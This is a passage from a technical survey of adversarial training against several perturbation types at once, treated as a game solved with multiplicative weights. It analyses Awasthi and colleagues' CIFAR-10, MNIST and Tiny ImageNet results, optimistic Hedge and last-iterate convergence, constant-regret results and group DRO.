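On CIFAR-10, where images have 32 × 32 pixels, the ℓ∞ radius was 0.06 in both representations. With the scaling above, brightening every pixel by c changes only V(0, 0), by 32c. The pixel attacker can therefore brighten the whole image by 0.06, but the DCT attacker only by about 0.002. Changing a single pixel by 1 changes no coefficient by more than 2/32 = 0.0625, so the DCT attacker can change one pixel by 0.96, 16 times the pixel attacker's limit. Awasthi and colleagues show photographs altered in this way that look the same as the originals, although their pixels differ by much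 more than 0.03, which most researchers accept as an invisible change.

The two ℓ2 attacks are nearly identical. If the transform preserves the ℓ2 norm, both attackers can make the same changes, apart from the final correction of pixel values. The CIFAR-10 results support this, with accuracies under the two attacks never differing by more than 0.2 points. The six attacks therefore include about five distinct types, and a method that gives each attack an equal share devotes a third of its training to ℓ2.

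### An error that adds instead of multiplying

The theorem uses an oracle with an additive error. For any weights w on the attacks, it returns a model x̂ with

L(x̂, w) ≤ min over x of L(x, w) + δ

Suppose all losses lie between 0 and B, and let τ again be the lowest worst-type loss of any single model. After a number of rounds T of order B² ln m / ε², the averaged ensemble P̄ satisfies

worst-type loss of P̄ ≤ τ + ε + δ

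(Awasthi and colleagues write R for B and k for m.) The proof has the same structure as Chen and colleagues' 2017 proof, but adds δ in each round instead of multiplying by α. The same steps would give the game value v in place of τ. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the bound also covers averaged predictions, by Jensen's inequality.

When the losses are small, an additive error allows a higher loss than a multiplicative factor does. If the best weighted loss is 0.02, an oracle with α = 1.2 must return a model with a loss of at most 0.024, but one with δ = 0.05 may return a model whose loss is as high as 0.07.

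With the standard constant, T = B² ln m / (2ε²) rounds are enough, and the best step size is η = 4ε/B². The printed theorem has η of order ε/B, which would be right if the update first divided each loss by B, but the printed algorithm does not do this. For error rates, B is 1, so the two step sizes are of the same order.

With six attacks and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires 359 rounds. Awasthi and colleagues took about 7.7 hours to train one network against one attack on CIFAR-10, so training 359 separate networks would take nearly four months. Their practical method took 9.5 hours.

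### What the practical version gives up

The practical method trains the same ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in every round. It runs for 40 rounds of five epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and 20 rounds of three epochs on MNIST. The weights on the attack types change only between rounds. The method differs from the theorem in four ways.

Within a round, each mini-batch undergoes a single attack, drawn with probability equal to that attack's weight. This is the least harmful departure because the weights stay fixed during the round, so the network still trains on all the attacks in proportion to their weights, but with more noise.

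The network also keeps its parameters from one round to the next. The theorem allows any starting point, provided that the oracle ends within δ of the best model for the current weights. Five epochs are probably not enough for that, especially in the first rounds, when the network has barely learned anything. The proof needs only the average of δ over the rounds, but that average includes the early ones. The early rounds also affect later weights, because each weight depends on the total loss since the start. An attack that causes high loss on a half-trained network keeps the extra weight it gained then, even if the finished network handles it well.

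Awasthi and colleagues update the weights using losses on images held back from training, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for MNIST. This avoids the problem with Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks, which made no errors on their training images. If a network's training did not depend on the held-back images, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 95% probability, all six error rates measured on 5,000 images are within 2.3 percentage points of the true rates. This holds exactly only in the first of the 40 rounds, because the same images are used in every round and influence later training through the weights. Holding images back also means that the regret bound applies to losses on those images, while the network minimises losses on the training images. The difference between these losses is included in δ.

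Finally, the practical algorithm departs from the theorem in its output, averaging the parameters of the last three networks instead of combining all T networks. Averaging parameters would be safe if the losses were convex in them, and Awasthi and colleagues call this step a near-convexity assumption. The proof also doesn't cover dropping the first 37 networks, because low regret over 40 rounds places little restriction on the last three. For a three-round game that starts from equal weights, the regret bound is about 0.55 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. Awasthi and colleagues used only the last three networks because this did better than averaging the parameters from every round.

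Even without the departures, the regret term for six attacks and losses between 0 and 1 is 0.15 after 40 rounds and 0.21 after 20. The theorem explains why the method is reasonable to try, but the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Awasthi and colleagues compared the method with two simpler rules. The greedy rule trains for a whole round on the attack with the worst result on the held-back images. The other rule cycles through the attacks, one per mini-batch. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the spread over repeated runs.

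| | Multiplicative weights, last three averaged | Multiplicative weights, last network | Taking turns | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ℓ∞ | 39.13 ± 1.74 | 35.70 ± 6.36 | 29.99 ± 1.49 | 36.03 ± 6.69 |
| Pixel ℓ2 | 71.27 ± 0.22 | 69.51 ± 2.21 | 71.92 ± 0.36 | 69.03 ± 1.58 |
| Pixel ℓ1 | 46.90 ± 1.46 | 44.22 ± 4.79 | 53.45 ± 0.70 | 45.84 ± 2.85 |
| DCT ℓ∞ | 42.27 ± 2.77 | 39.44 ± 6.76 | 45.63 ± 1.75 | 44.72 ± 8.60 |
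| DCT ℓ2 | 71.24 ± 0.12 | 69.66 ± 2.21 | 72.01 ± 0.28 | 68.99 ± 1.58 |
| DCT ℓ1 | 42.96 ± 1.12 | 39.62 ± 5.71 | 41.44 ± 0.82 | 37.51 ± 6.78 |
| Worst attack | 39.13 ± 1.74 | 35.70 ± 6.36 | 29.99 ± 1.49 | 34.62 ± 5.60 |
| Worst attack on each image | 36.18 ± 1.89 | 33.17 ± 5.95 | 29.70 ± 1.42 | 31.95 ± 4.55 |
| No attack | 80.66 ± 0.89 | 79.64 ± 0.51 | 81.80 ± 0.38 | 78.56 ± 1.46 |

The greedy rule's figure for the worst attack is lower than any of its six separate figures because the worst attack varied between runs.

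The full method did 9 points better than taking turns on the pixel ℓ∞ attack, the hardest, but lost 6.6 points on pixel ℓ1 and 3.4 on DCT ℓ∞. This trade fits the minimax objective, which optimises for the worst case. Averaged over the six attacks, taking turns was marginally better, at 52.4% against 52.3%. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes training on the average as a defence against an attacker who picks the type at random. A developer who expects that kind of attacker gains nothing from the weights here.

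A network's accuracy on its worst attack cannot exceed the best accuracy any network can reach on pixel ℓ∞ alone. The specialist for that attack reached 44.0%. If that is close to the best possible, the full method could have gained at most about five more points.

Awasthi and colleagues averaged parameters only for multiplicative weights, though they could have done so for the greedy rule as well. This averaging accounts for more than three quarters of the 4.5-point lead over the greedy rule. Without it, multiplicative weights had an accuracy of 35.70% under the worst attack and the greedy rule 34.62%, a difference of about one point when both vary by about six. Averaging also cut the spread from 6.36 to 1.74. The lead over taking turns is better supported, though there too the last network varied a lot from run to run.

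Averaging the predictions of the last three networks instead of their parameters is closer to the theorem. It raised accuracy under the worst attack from 39.13% to 40.52% and under the worst attack on each image from 36.18% to 37.76%, but it requires running three networks on every image. Awasthi and colleagues call the loss from averaging parameters negligible. The loss is small but probably real, since averaged predictions did better on all six attacks. On MNIST, averaged parameters did better by 0.3 points. Averaging parameters can produce a useless network when the hidden units are in different orders, but this problem hardly arises here because all three sets of parameters come from the last stretch of one training run.

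Training against all six attacks took 9.51 hours, 24% longer than against pixel ℓ∞ alone. The greedy rule took 8.70 hours. Taking turns took 10.61, probably because the ℓ1 attack needs 20 steps, twice as many as the others, and taking turns uses it for a third of all batches. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that training time grows more slowly than the number of attacks, but the number of altered held-back images grows in proportion to it. Each round attacks every held-back image in all six ways, which makes 30,000 altered images for every 225,000 in training, and the two numbers would be equal with 45 attack types.

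### MNIST, a larger data set and rotations

Awasthi and colleagues repeated the six-attack comparison on MNIST and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They also ran a further test on CIFAR-10 with a family of three attacks: the pixel ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The Tiny ImageNet figures come from a stronger attack with 20 random restarts.

| Test | Accuracy under | Multiplicative weights, last three averaged | Multiplicative weights, last network | Taking turns | Greedy |
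|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Worst attack | 57.57 ± 8.46 | 57.64 ± 7.83 | 9.76 ± 8.69 | 22.13 ± 17.17 |
| | Worst on each image | 35.87 ± 6.69 | 35.30 ± 4.48 | 3.72 ± 4.96 | 12.32 ± 9.80 |
| | No attack | 91.43 ± 9.61 | 91.00 ± 10.50 | 60.93 ± 32.31 | 77.16 ± 37.64 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Worst attack | 14.97 ± 0.25 | 14.80 ± 0.26 | 12.54 ± 0.20 | 13.42 ± 3.63 |
| | Worst on each image | 14.20 ± 0.18 | 14.04 ± 0.24 | 12.10 ± 0.27 | 11.90 ± 3.05 |
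| | No attack | 45.71 ± 0.48 | 45.48 ± 0.29 | 46.75 ± 0.23 | 44.37 ± 1.46 |
| Rotations | Worst attack | 32.94 ± 2.53 | 33.96 ± 3.96 | 19.71 ± 13.59 | 24.14 ± 21.55 |
| | Worst on each image | 21.04 ± 2.04 | 20.80 ± 3.39 | 11.97 ± 8.42 | 17.79 ± 16.03 |
| | No attack | 79.03 ± 0.91 | 78.52 ± 1.97 | 72.73 ± 4.92 | 84.81 ± 5.64 |

Multiplicative weights has a large lead on MNIST that does not depend on averaging, but the two baselines did not train properly. A mean accuracy of 77% on clean digits, with a spread of 38 points, is about what five runs would give if four reached 95% and the fifth stayed at chance. Multiplicative weights seems to have mostly avoided such failures, though its 91% on clean digits is also poor. The ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, larger than the usual 0.3, may have made training fragile for every method.

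The results on Tiny ImageNet are the clearest evidence that the weights help. Every method except the greedy one varied by less than 0.3 points under the worst attack, and multiplicative weights beat taking turns by 2.3 points even without averaging. The gain is modest and came with a drop of about a point in accuracy on clean images. Multiplicative weights also beat the greedy rule by 1.4 points, but this is smaller than the greedy rule's own spread.

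The same is true of rotations, where the lead over the greedy rule was 8.8 points and the greedy rule varied by more than 20 points. Accuracy in this test was 32.9% under the worst single attack but 21.0% when the attacker could choose the attack for each image, because rotations and pixel changes often cause errors on different photographs. These two measures of the worst case were only three points apart for the six attacks on CIFAR-10.

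### Why the greedy rule was unstable

The greedy rule trains on a single attack for a whole round, during which the network can lose much of its resistance to the others. Awasthi and colleagues note that the second-hardest attack may be almost as harmful as the hardest but gets no training until it becomes the hardest. The final network therefore depends heavily on which attack came last. In the rotation test, the greedy rule's accuracy averaged 61% on rotations and 25% on pixel ℓ∞ attacks, with spreads of more than 20 points on both, as one would expect if different runs produced networks that resisted different attacks.

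Wang, Wei and colleagues, who found that training on one attack at a time lost more accuracy than it gained, offer an approximate calculation of how far such training can safely go. Let g be the length of the gradient of the average loss over the attacks, ψ the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the attack in use, and λ the largest curvature of the average loss. If training on that attack moves the parameters by a distance s, the average loss changes by at most about

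−g s cos ψ + λs²/2

The first term is the benefit that training on one attack brings to all of them. The second grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds the first. The average loss cannot rise as long as s is below 2g cos ψ / λ. For example, with g = 1, λ = 10 and cos ψ = 0.3, the limit is 0.06. When two attacks conflict, ψ is close to a right angle and the limit is close to zero.

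Drawing a new attack for every batch limits movement in any one direction. Alternating between attacks does this too, and its results on CIFAR-10 varied little between runs, but its weakness there was training as much on easy attacks as on hard ones. The calculation does not explain why it failed so badly on MNIST.

### Harm that the attack does not find

If type i is an attack, nobody can compute the maximum inside L_i(x) for a large network. Projected gradient ascent follows the slope from a starting point and returns one permitted change. The loss at that change cannot exceed the maximum, so the measured loss, written L̂_i(x), is a lower bound:

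L̂_i(x) ≤ L_i(x)

Call the difference the attack gap. The game runs entirely on measured losses, and its guarantee is therefore about them. Let G be the largest attack gap of any type, averaged over the T networks. Since measured losses never exceed true ones, the best achievable worst-type loss is no higher when measured than in truth, and the theorem gives

true worst-type loss of P̄ ≤ τ + ε + δ + G

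G is separate from the training error δ, and a perfect learner with δ = 0 can still have a large G. Suppose there is one attack and two networks. The first network has a true loss of 0.40 and a measured loss of 0.38. The second has a true loss of 0.90 but a measured loss of only 0.20, because its gradients don't help the attack find its weaknesses. A perfect learner returns the second network because it minimises the measured loss, so better training can make the true loss worse.

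The problem would remain even if δ were defined by true losses, because the weighting player would still update on measured losses. If the attack for one type underestimates the loss by 0.1 in every round and η = 0.5, then after 40 rounds that type's weight relative to the others is less than a seventh of what it would have been with the true losses.

Awasthi and colleagues' own tests show that the gap can be large. They attacked the trained networks again with 20 random restarts, keeping any change that fooled the network. The table gives accuracy under the worst attack.

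| | CIFAR-10, no restarts | CIFAR-10, 20 restarts | MNIST, no restarts | MNIST, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 34.62 | 32.50 | 22.13 | 7.31 |
| Taking turns | 29.99 | 28.28 | 9.76 | 5.19 |
| Multiplicative weights, last three averaged | 39.13 | 37.24 | 57.57 | 53.29 |

The ranking of the methods did not change, which supports the comparison between them, but the absolute figures are less reliable. On MNIST, the greedy rule lost two thirds of its measured robustness. For multiplicative weights, accuracy under the worst attack on each image fell from 35.87% to 28.09%, and another kind of attack might lower it further.

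Even with restarts, the ℓ∞ attack seems to have missed many adversarial examples on MNIST. With 20 restarts, the greedy rule's networks classified 53.5% of digits correctly under the ℓ∞ attack and 7.5% under the ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2 attacker had a radius of 1, so it could change at most six pixels by more than 0.4, the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ∞ attacker could have made the same changes unless the ℓ2 attacker concentrated its budget on those few pixels. The true accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is therefore probably far below 53.5%. This check takes little compute and works for any family of attacks. If one attacker's successful changes lie within another's limits, the second attacker's measured loss should be at least as high.

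Montasser makes a corresponding distinction in learning theory. Some of his guarantees for unknown perturbation sets hold against every permitted change but require a perfect attack oracle, which always finds a harmful change if there is one. Another needs only an ordinary attack algorithm that the learner can run, but holds only against that algorithm. He leaves open whether there is anything useful between these two cases. A developer could also replace the measured losses in the game with proven upper bounds on the true losses, which some certification methods provide. The guarantee would then cover every permitted change, but the bound would be higher wherever the certificates are loose.

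### Later methods

No replication of the 2021 experiments appears to have been published. Later work has kept drawing one attack at a time but has mostly changed the rule for choosing it. *Cooperation or Competition* (2023) treats the attacks as players and adapts their budgets so that no single attack dominates the training. *WAT* (2023) stays closer to the game but puts the weights on image classes instead of attacks. It uses no-regret updates to protect the class on which an adversarially trained network does worst, and proves a guarantee for that class.

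The most recent relative, which Wang, Wei and colleagues presented in November 2026, is called Calibrated Adversarial Sampling. It fine-tunes an already robust network against 21 attacks. Multiplicative weights needs the loss on every attack before each update. The new method sees only the loss of the attack it has just used, a setting known as a multi-armed bandit after a gambler who must choose between slot machines. It gives each attack v a score

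exp(αR_v) + √(2 ln N / N_v)

where α is now a scaling constant, N_v counts how often the method has used the attack, and N is the total count. The second term favours attacks that it has rarely tried. The reward R_v is high if the attack's own loss has been falling and if losses under other attacks fell while it was in use. The probability of drawing an attack is proportional to this score times an importance weight that the developer sets.

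If an attack stays harmful however much the network trains on it, multiplicative weights keeps raising that attack's weight, while the bandit rule gives it a low reward because training on it brings no progress. The bandit rule may be sensible for a developer who cares about average accuracy, which is what Wang, Wei and colleagues report, but it offers no protection against the worst attack type.

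On CIFAR-10, the differences between the methods that draw one attack at a time were within the spread. The bandit rule averaged 51.79 ± 0.35%, drawing attacks with fixed probabilities averaged 51.41 ± 0.40%, and a rule that favours attacks with low accuracy averaged 51.50 ± 0.33%. Computing all 21 attacks at every step took about 20 times as long and gave 51.46%, so drawing one attack at a time did not reduce performance on this measure.

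On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a fixed order of attacks reached 53.0% and random draws with fixed probabilities reached 55.9%. In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues compared multiplicative weights with a fixed order but not with random draws at equal weights, so part of the method's lead over the fixed order may come from the random order rather than the weights. A test against equal random draws, with the same parameter averaging for both, would show how much the multiplicative update adds. Wang, Wei and colleagues did not use multiplicative weights as a baseline.

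All these methods also assume that the developer can list the attacks in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers a developer who has already released a defended model when researchers publish a new kind of attack, such as one that shifts parts of the image. The game's guarantee covers only attack types in the family, so the developer has to add the new one and resume training.

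## 2018 to 2026: The last model, cycling weights and faster convergence

Awasthi and colleagues kept only the last three of their 40 networks, and a developer who wants to run a single network would prefer to keep only the last. The guarantee covers neither choice. In the running example with A, B and C, the averaged ensemble has a worst-type loss of 0.3 after 100 rounds, while the last model, B, has a worst-type loss of 0.5. The last three models are B, A and B, and drawing one of them at random gives an expected loss of 0.37 on blur. Running more rounds does not help, because a regret bound limits only the average loss, and replacing the last of T models with the worst possible model raises that average by at most 1/T.

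### When both players use multiplicative weights

The learner in that example always returns the best model for the current weights. Game theorists have mostly studied a more symmetrical game, in which the learner also uses multiplicative weights. The learner keeps a probability for each model on a finite list and, after each round, lowers the probabilities of models with high loss. Both players then have low regret, so their average choices approach an equilibrium, a pair of optimal mixtures.

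Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the players' choices themselves move away from a fully mixed equilibrium, which gives every option of both players a positive probability. Play drifts towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero, even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, gave a short, independent proof of the same result for constant step sizes.

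For two players with the same step size, the proof goes as follows. Write P_t for the learner's mixture in round t, and P* and w* for the equilibrium. Measure each player's distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Inserting the update rule gives, for the weighting player,

change in distance
= ln[ w_{t,1} exp(η L_1(P_t)) + ... + w_{t,m} exp(η L_m(P_t)) ] − η L(P_t, w*)
≥ η [ L(P_t, w_t) − L(P_t, w*) ]

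because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The same calculation for the learner gives a change of at least η [ L(P*, w_t) − L(P_t, w_t) ]. Adding the two,

total change ≥ η [ L(P*, w_t) − L(P_t, w*) ]

In a fully mixed equilibrium, every perturbation type has the same loss under P*, the game value v, since otherwise the weighting player would drop the easier ones. Every model likewise has weighted loss v under w*. Both terms in the bracket therefore equal v, and the total distance never falls. It grows in any round where either player's options differ in loss.

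If the players adjusted their probabilities continuously, the distance would stay constant and play would circle the equilibrium forever. Cheung explains that each discrete step adds a small outward error, and that these errors accumulate however small the step size.

The running example is not fully mixed, because its equilibrium leaves out C and rotation. Bailey and Piliouras show that play in such games concentrates on the strategies used in equilibrium, but diverges from the equilibrium mix of those strategies. Here those strategies are A and B for the learner, and blur and noise for the weighting player. When the learner favours A, the weighting player moves towards noise. The learner then moves towards B, the weight returns to blur, and the cycle starts again.

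Near the equilibrium, with η = 0.5 for both players, one circuit takes about 63 rounds and the swings grow by about 37%. A learner that starts by drawing A with probability 0.6 draws it with probability about 0.63 one circuit later. With η = 0.05, a circuit takes about 628 rounds and the swings grow by only 3%.

### Counting the latest loss twice

Since both players in this game change gradually, the losses that one of them faces in the next round will resemble those of the last. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, used this with a small change to the update. The player treats the latest loss as a forecast of the next one and adds the forecast to the running total, so the latest loss counts twice. The method is called optimistic multiplicative weights, or Optimistic Hedge. For the weighting player, the rule is

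w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} · exp( η [ 2 L_i(x_t) − L_i(x_{t−1}) ] ) / Z_t

The subtracted term takes back the forecast from the round before.

Let e_t be the forecast error in round t, the largest difference on any type between the loss and its forecast. The analysis by Rakhlin and Sridharan gives

regret ≤ ln m / η + (η/2) (e_1² + ... + e_T²)

The plain update's bound has ηT/8 as its second term, however predictable the losses are. With exact forecasts, the optimistic player's regret stops growing. If every forecast is wrong by 1, the best step size gives a bound of √(2T ln m), twice that of the plain update.

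A faster rate therefore requires an opponent who changes slowly. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, proved a version of the bound that shows how two optimistic players keep each other slow. Let s_t be the movement of the weights in round t, the sum of the absolute changes in all m weights. Then

regret ≤ ln m / η + η (e_1² + ... + e_T²) − (s_1² + ... + s_T²) / (4η)

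Each player's losses are averages over the opponent's options, so its forecast error is at most the opponent's movement. If η is at most 1/2, then when we add the two players' bounds, the movement subtracted in each bound cancels the forecast errors in the other. With k models on the learner's list, the combined bound is (ln m + ln k)/η, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

With three models and three perturbation types, setting η = 1/2 limits the sum of the two players' regrets to 4.4. Dividing this limit by the number of rounds, T, bounds the gap between the averaged mixture's loss on its worst perturbation type and the lowest loss under the average weights. After 100 rounds the bound is 0.044, compared with 0.148 for two plain players. Halving the bound takes twice as many rounds, compared with four times as many for plain players.

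The opponent does not have to be optimistic too. Rakhlin and Sridharan note that if the opponent uses plain multiplicative weights with a step size proportional to 1/√T, its weights change slowly enough that the optimistic player's regret per round is of order log T / T.

### Convergence in the last round

Optimism also reverses the spiral, so in the game of A and B against blur and noise, with η = 0.5, the swings near the equilibrium shrink by about 27% per circuit. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the players' current mixtures converge to the equilibrium in any finite zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, if both players start from equal probabilities and use a small enough constant step size. In the first phase of the proof, the Kullback–Leibler distance to the equilibrium falls by at least an amount of order η³ per round. Once the mixtures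 are close to the equilibrium, the update is a contraction, so they converge to it. The theorem doesn't specify how small the step size must be, and the proof may need a different step size for each phase.

The running example has a unique equilibrium, so the theorem applies, and the learner's mixture converges to probability one half on A and one half on B. A developer no longer has to average over the rounds, but still has to keep both models because the limit is a mixture of the two rather than a single model.

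A single model could be enough if the list includes D, with losses of (0.25, 0.25, 0.2), because the learner's optimal mixture is then D alone. But any weighting with no weight on rotation and between 0.375 and 0.625 on blur is optimal for the weighting player, so the equilibrium is not unique and the theorem does not apply. Such ties are rare. If D's loss on noise were 0.26 instead of 0.25, the equilibrium would be unique, with about 98% of the learner's probability on D and 2% on B.

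Last-round convergence may also be slow, and *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) examines the games in which it is. The optimistic update can fail to converge if the table of losses changes during play. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) proves this for a game whose losses vary periodically while its equilibrium stays the same. This matters for training because the models a network can reach in a few epochs depend on where it starts, so the learner's options differ from round to round.

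### Constant regret in 2026

In 2026, several groups proved that every player's regret can stay below a fixed limit forever in any finite game, with any number of players. For two-player zero-sum games, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, credit constant regret to earlier work by Rakhlin and Sridharan. With more players, or losses that do not cancel, limiting the sum of the regrets is not enough to limit each player's regret. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, point out that one player's negative regret can offset another's large positive regret. This matters less in robust training because the gap between the two sides of the game depends only on the sum.

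All the new results assume a fixed game in which every player follows the same rule. The players choose mixtures of their options simultaneously, and each then sees the exact expected loss of every option. Liu and colleagues forecast the next losses from a cascade of moving averages, one for each player. Abbadi and colleagues use a discounted combination of past rounds that also grows with the number of players. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) uses only the previous round, and its forecast multiplies an option's weight instead of being added to the option's running total.

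Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, showed that ordinary Optimistic Hedge also has constant regret, but the proof does not give the size of the constant. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) worked out its size in November, in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. The table lists the limits for N players with at most d options each.

| Result | Limit on each player's regret |
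|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Order N²¹ (ln d)⁴ |
| Abbadi and colleagues | 45(N + 1)³ (16 + 4 ln d + (ln d)²), for payoffs from −1 to 1 |
| Soleymani and Piliouras | 96√N (2 + ln d) |
| Ha, Optimistic Hedge | Finite, size unknown |
| Dagan and colleagues, Optimistic Hedge | Order d ln d for two players; at least exponential in d for some games with three |

These limits are too large to be useful in a game where every round trains a network. With two players and 15 options each, the limit from Soleymani and Piliouras is about 639. The plain bound, √((T/2) ln 15), stays below that for the first 300,000 rounds.

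The learner also has too many possible networks to track. Each of Chen and colleagues' digit networks has about 814,000 parameters. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the set of possible networks is finite, and the natural logarithm of its size is about 18 million. The theorems formally cover this game, but the learner would have to keep a probability for every possible network and evaluate all of them in every round. The oracle in robust training avoids this by returning one good network.

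### A learner that jumps

If a learner returns the best model for the current weights, that model can change abruptly. In the running example, a tiny shift of weight from blur to noise replaces A with B, which raises the loss on blur by 0.4 and lowers the loss on noise by 0.4. The forecast is therefore off by 0.4 in every round after the first, and the sum of squared errors grows in proportion to T.

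The optimistic update even increases regret here. After a round with A, the totals and the forecast both favour noise, so the learner answers with B, the specialist for noise. The totals are then tied but the forecast favours blur, so the learner returns to A. Once rotation has lost nearly all its weight, a plain weighting player with η = 0.5 collects about 0.290 per round, and an optimistic one about 0.270. Always betting on blur, or always on noise, would have collected 0.300, so regret per round is 0.010 for the plain player and 0.030 for the optimistic one.

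A formula from Dagan and colleagues explains the factor of three. When the losses oscillate slightly with a period of q rounds, the optimistic player's regret per round is, to leading order, proportional to

1/2 − cos(2π/q)

Without the forecast, the cosine disappears, so the plain update has a value of 1/2 for every period. For slow oscillations, the optimistic value approaches −1/2 and regret falls. The optimistic value is zero at a period of six rounds, equals the plain value at four, and reaches 3/2 at two, the period of the alternation between A and B.

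The lower bound for three players uses the same weakness. Two players drive each other into a cycle of period four, and the third only observes them. A small step size can produce only slow oscillations directly, so Dagan and colleagues build the fast cycle in stages. Each stage has eight options per player and half the period of the stage before. The observer's regret grows in proportion to T unless the step size is exponentially small. A weighting player facing a jumping trainer is in much the same position as this observer.

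In the running example, the averaged ensemble is still half A and half B, so its worst-type loss is 0.3 with either update. However, the guarantee of faster convergence no longer holds. Regret grows in proportion to T at a fixed step size, so the step size has to shrink like 1/√T, which brings back the old, slower rate.

Best replies do not always jump from one round to the next. If D is available, the learner chooses it in every round, so the forecast is exact. Forecasts may also have been accurate in Chen and colleagues' test on corrupted digits, where the weights settled.

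### What a slowly changing learner would need

Suppose that the losses of the learner's best reply never change by more than K times the movement of the weights, so that e_t ≤ K s_t after the first round. The inequality of Syrgkanis and colleagues then gives a constant bound without any optimism on the learner's side. With η = 1/(2K), the subtracted movement cancels every forecast error except the first, which is at most 1, and

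regret ≤ ln m / η + η

For 15 perturbation types and K = 1, this totals 5.9. The averaged ensemble comes within 0.05 of the game value after 119 rounds, whereas the plain bound guarantees this only after 542.

Some convex problems meet this condition. If the slope of every loss L_i is at most G and its curvature is at least μ, the best parameters move by at most G/μ times the movement of the weights, so K = G²/μ is enough. Logistic regression with a quadratic penalty on bounded parameters is an example. In the running example no K works, because an arbitrarily small change in the weights causes the switch from A to B.

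No such K is known for a neural network. If each round starts from new random parameters, two runs under identical weights produce networks with different losses, so the forecast is wrong even when the weights have not changed. Continuing from the previous network with a few small steps makes the losses change more slowly. But the learner may then be far from the best reply, which adds its own regret per round to the bound, as when Pokutta and Xu let both players move simultaneously. Gradient steps keep this regret low when the losses are convex in the parameters, but there is no comparable guarantee against the best fixed network when the network is non-convex. The theory for the last round is even more limited. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) extends the convergence of the optimistic update to games that are convex for one player and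 concave for the other, but only from starting points close enough to the solution.

The weighting player's half of the bound holds for any network, because the weighted loss is always linear in the weights. A developer can therefore use the logged losses to check whether the optimistic update is worth using. With four types and 50 rounds, the plain regret bound is 0.12 per round. If no type's loss changes by more than 0.05 between rounds, the optimistic bound is about 0.012, leaving aside the first forecast and assuming a well-chosen step size. If the losses typically change by more than 0.5, the plain update has the better bound.

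## 2019 to 2026: Where weighting goes wrong in large networks

The weighting player sets its weights using only the measured losses, with either the plain or the optimistic update. A large network can bring all of these losses close to zero on the training data and still fail on new images. A loss can also stay high because of noise that training cannot remove, and the player then keeps adding weight to that perturbation type even though it does no good.

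### When every training loss is close to zero

Sagawa and colleagues ran into the problem of vanishing losses in 2019 with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. This method plays the same game with groups of training examples instead of perturbation types. Each group combines a label with a misleading clue. In their Waterbirds data, the label is waterbird or landbird and the clue is the background, which is water for most waterbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land, so a network can reach high average accuracy by mostly classifying the background.

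Group DRO updates the weights at every training step instead of once per round:

1. Draw a group at random, each with equal probability, and take training examples from it.
2. Apply the multiplicative update to that group's weight, using the loss on those examples.
3. Take a gradient step on the same loss, scaled by the group's new weight.

If the losses are convex in the parameters, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T. The experiments used large pretrained networks, which the proof does not cover. They included CelebA and MultiNLI as well as Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" wrongly suggest that two sentences contradict each other. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group of test examples, in per cent.

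| Data set | Regularisation | Plain training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. A network with zero loss on every group is optimal under any weights, so the game value on the training data is zero and the weighting player has nothing to gain. The weights also stop moving. With η = 0.1 and losses of 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio between two weights takes about 6,900 updates to double. The bound on the worst training loss still holds, but it says nothing about the test error, which is where the groups differ.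 (Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than plain training under these settings, although it gained 17 points on Waterbirds.)

Strong regularisation prevents the perfect fit. The penalty on large parameters was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, and early stopping ended training after a few epochs. The network then had to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another, and the weights determined the balance. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, plain training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5%. However, regularisation made plain training much worse, so the fair comparison for group DRO's 86.0% worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds is the 60.0% that plain training reached without strong regularisation, not the 6.7% it reached with it.

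### Why the weights wash out

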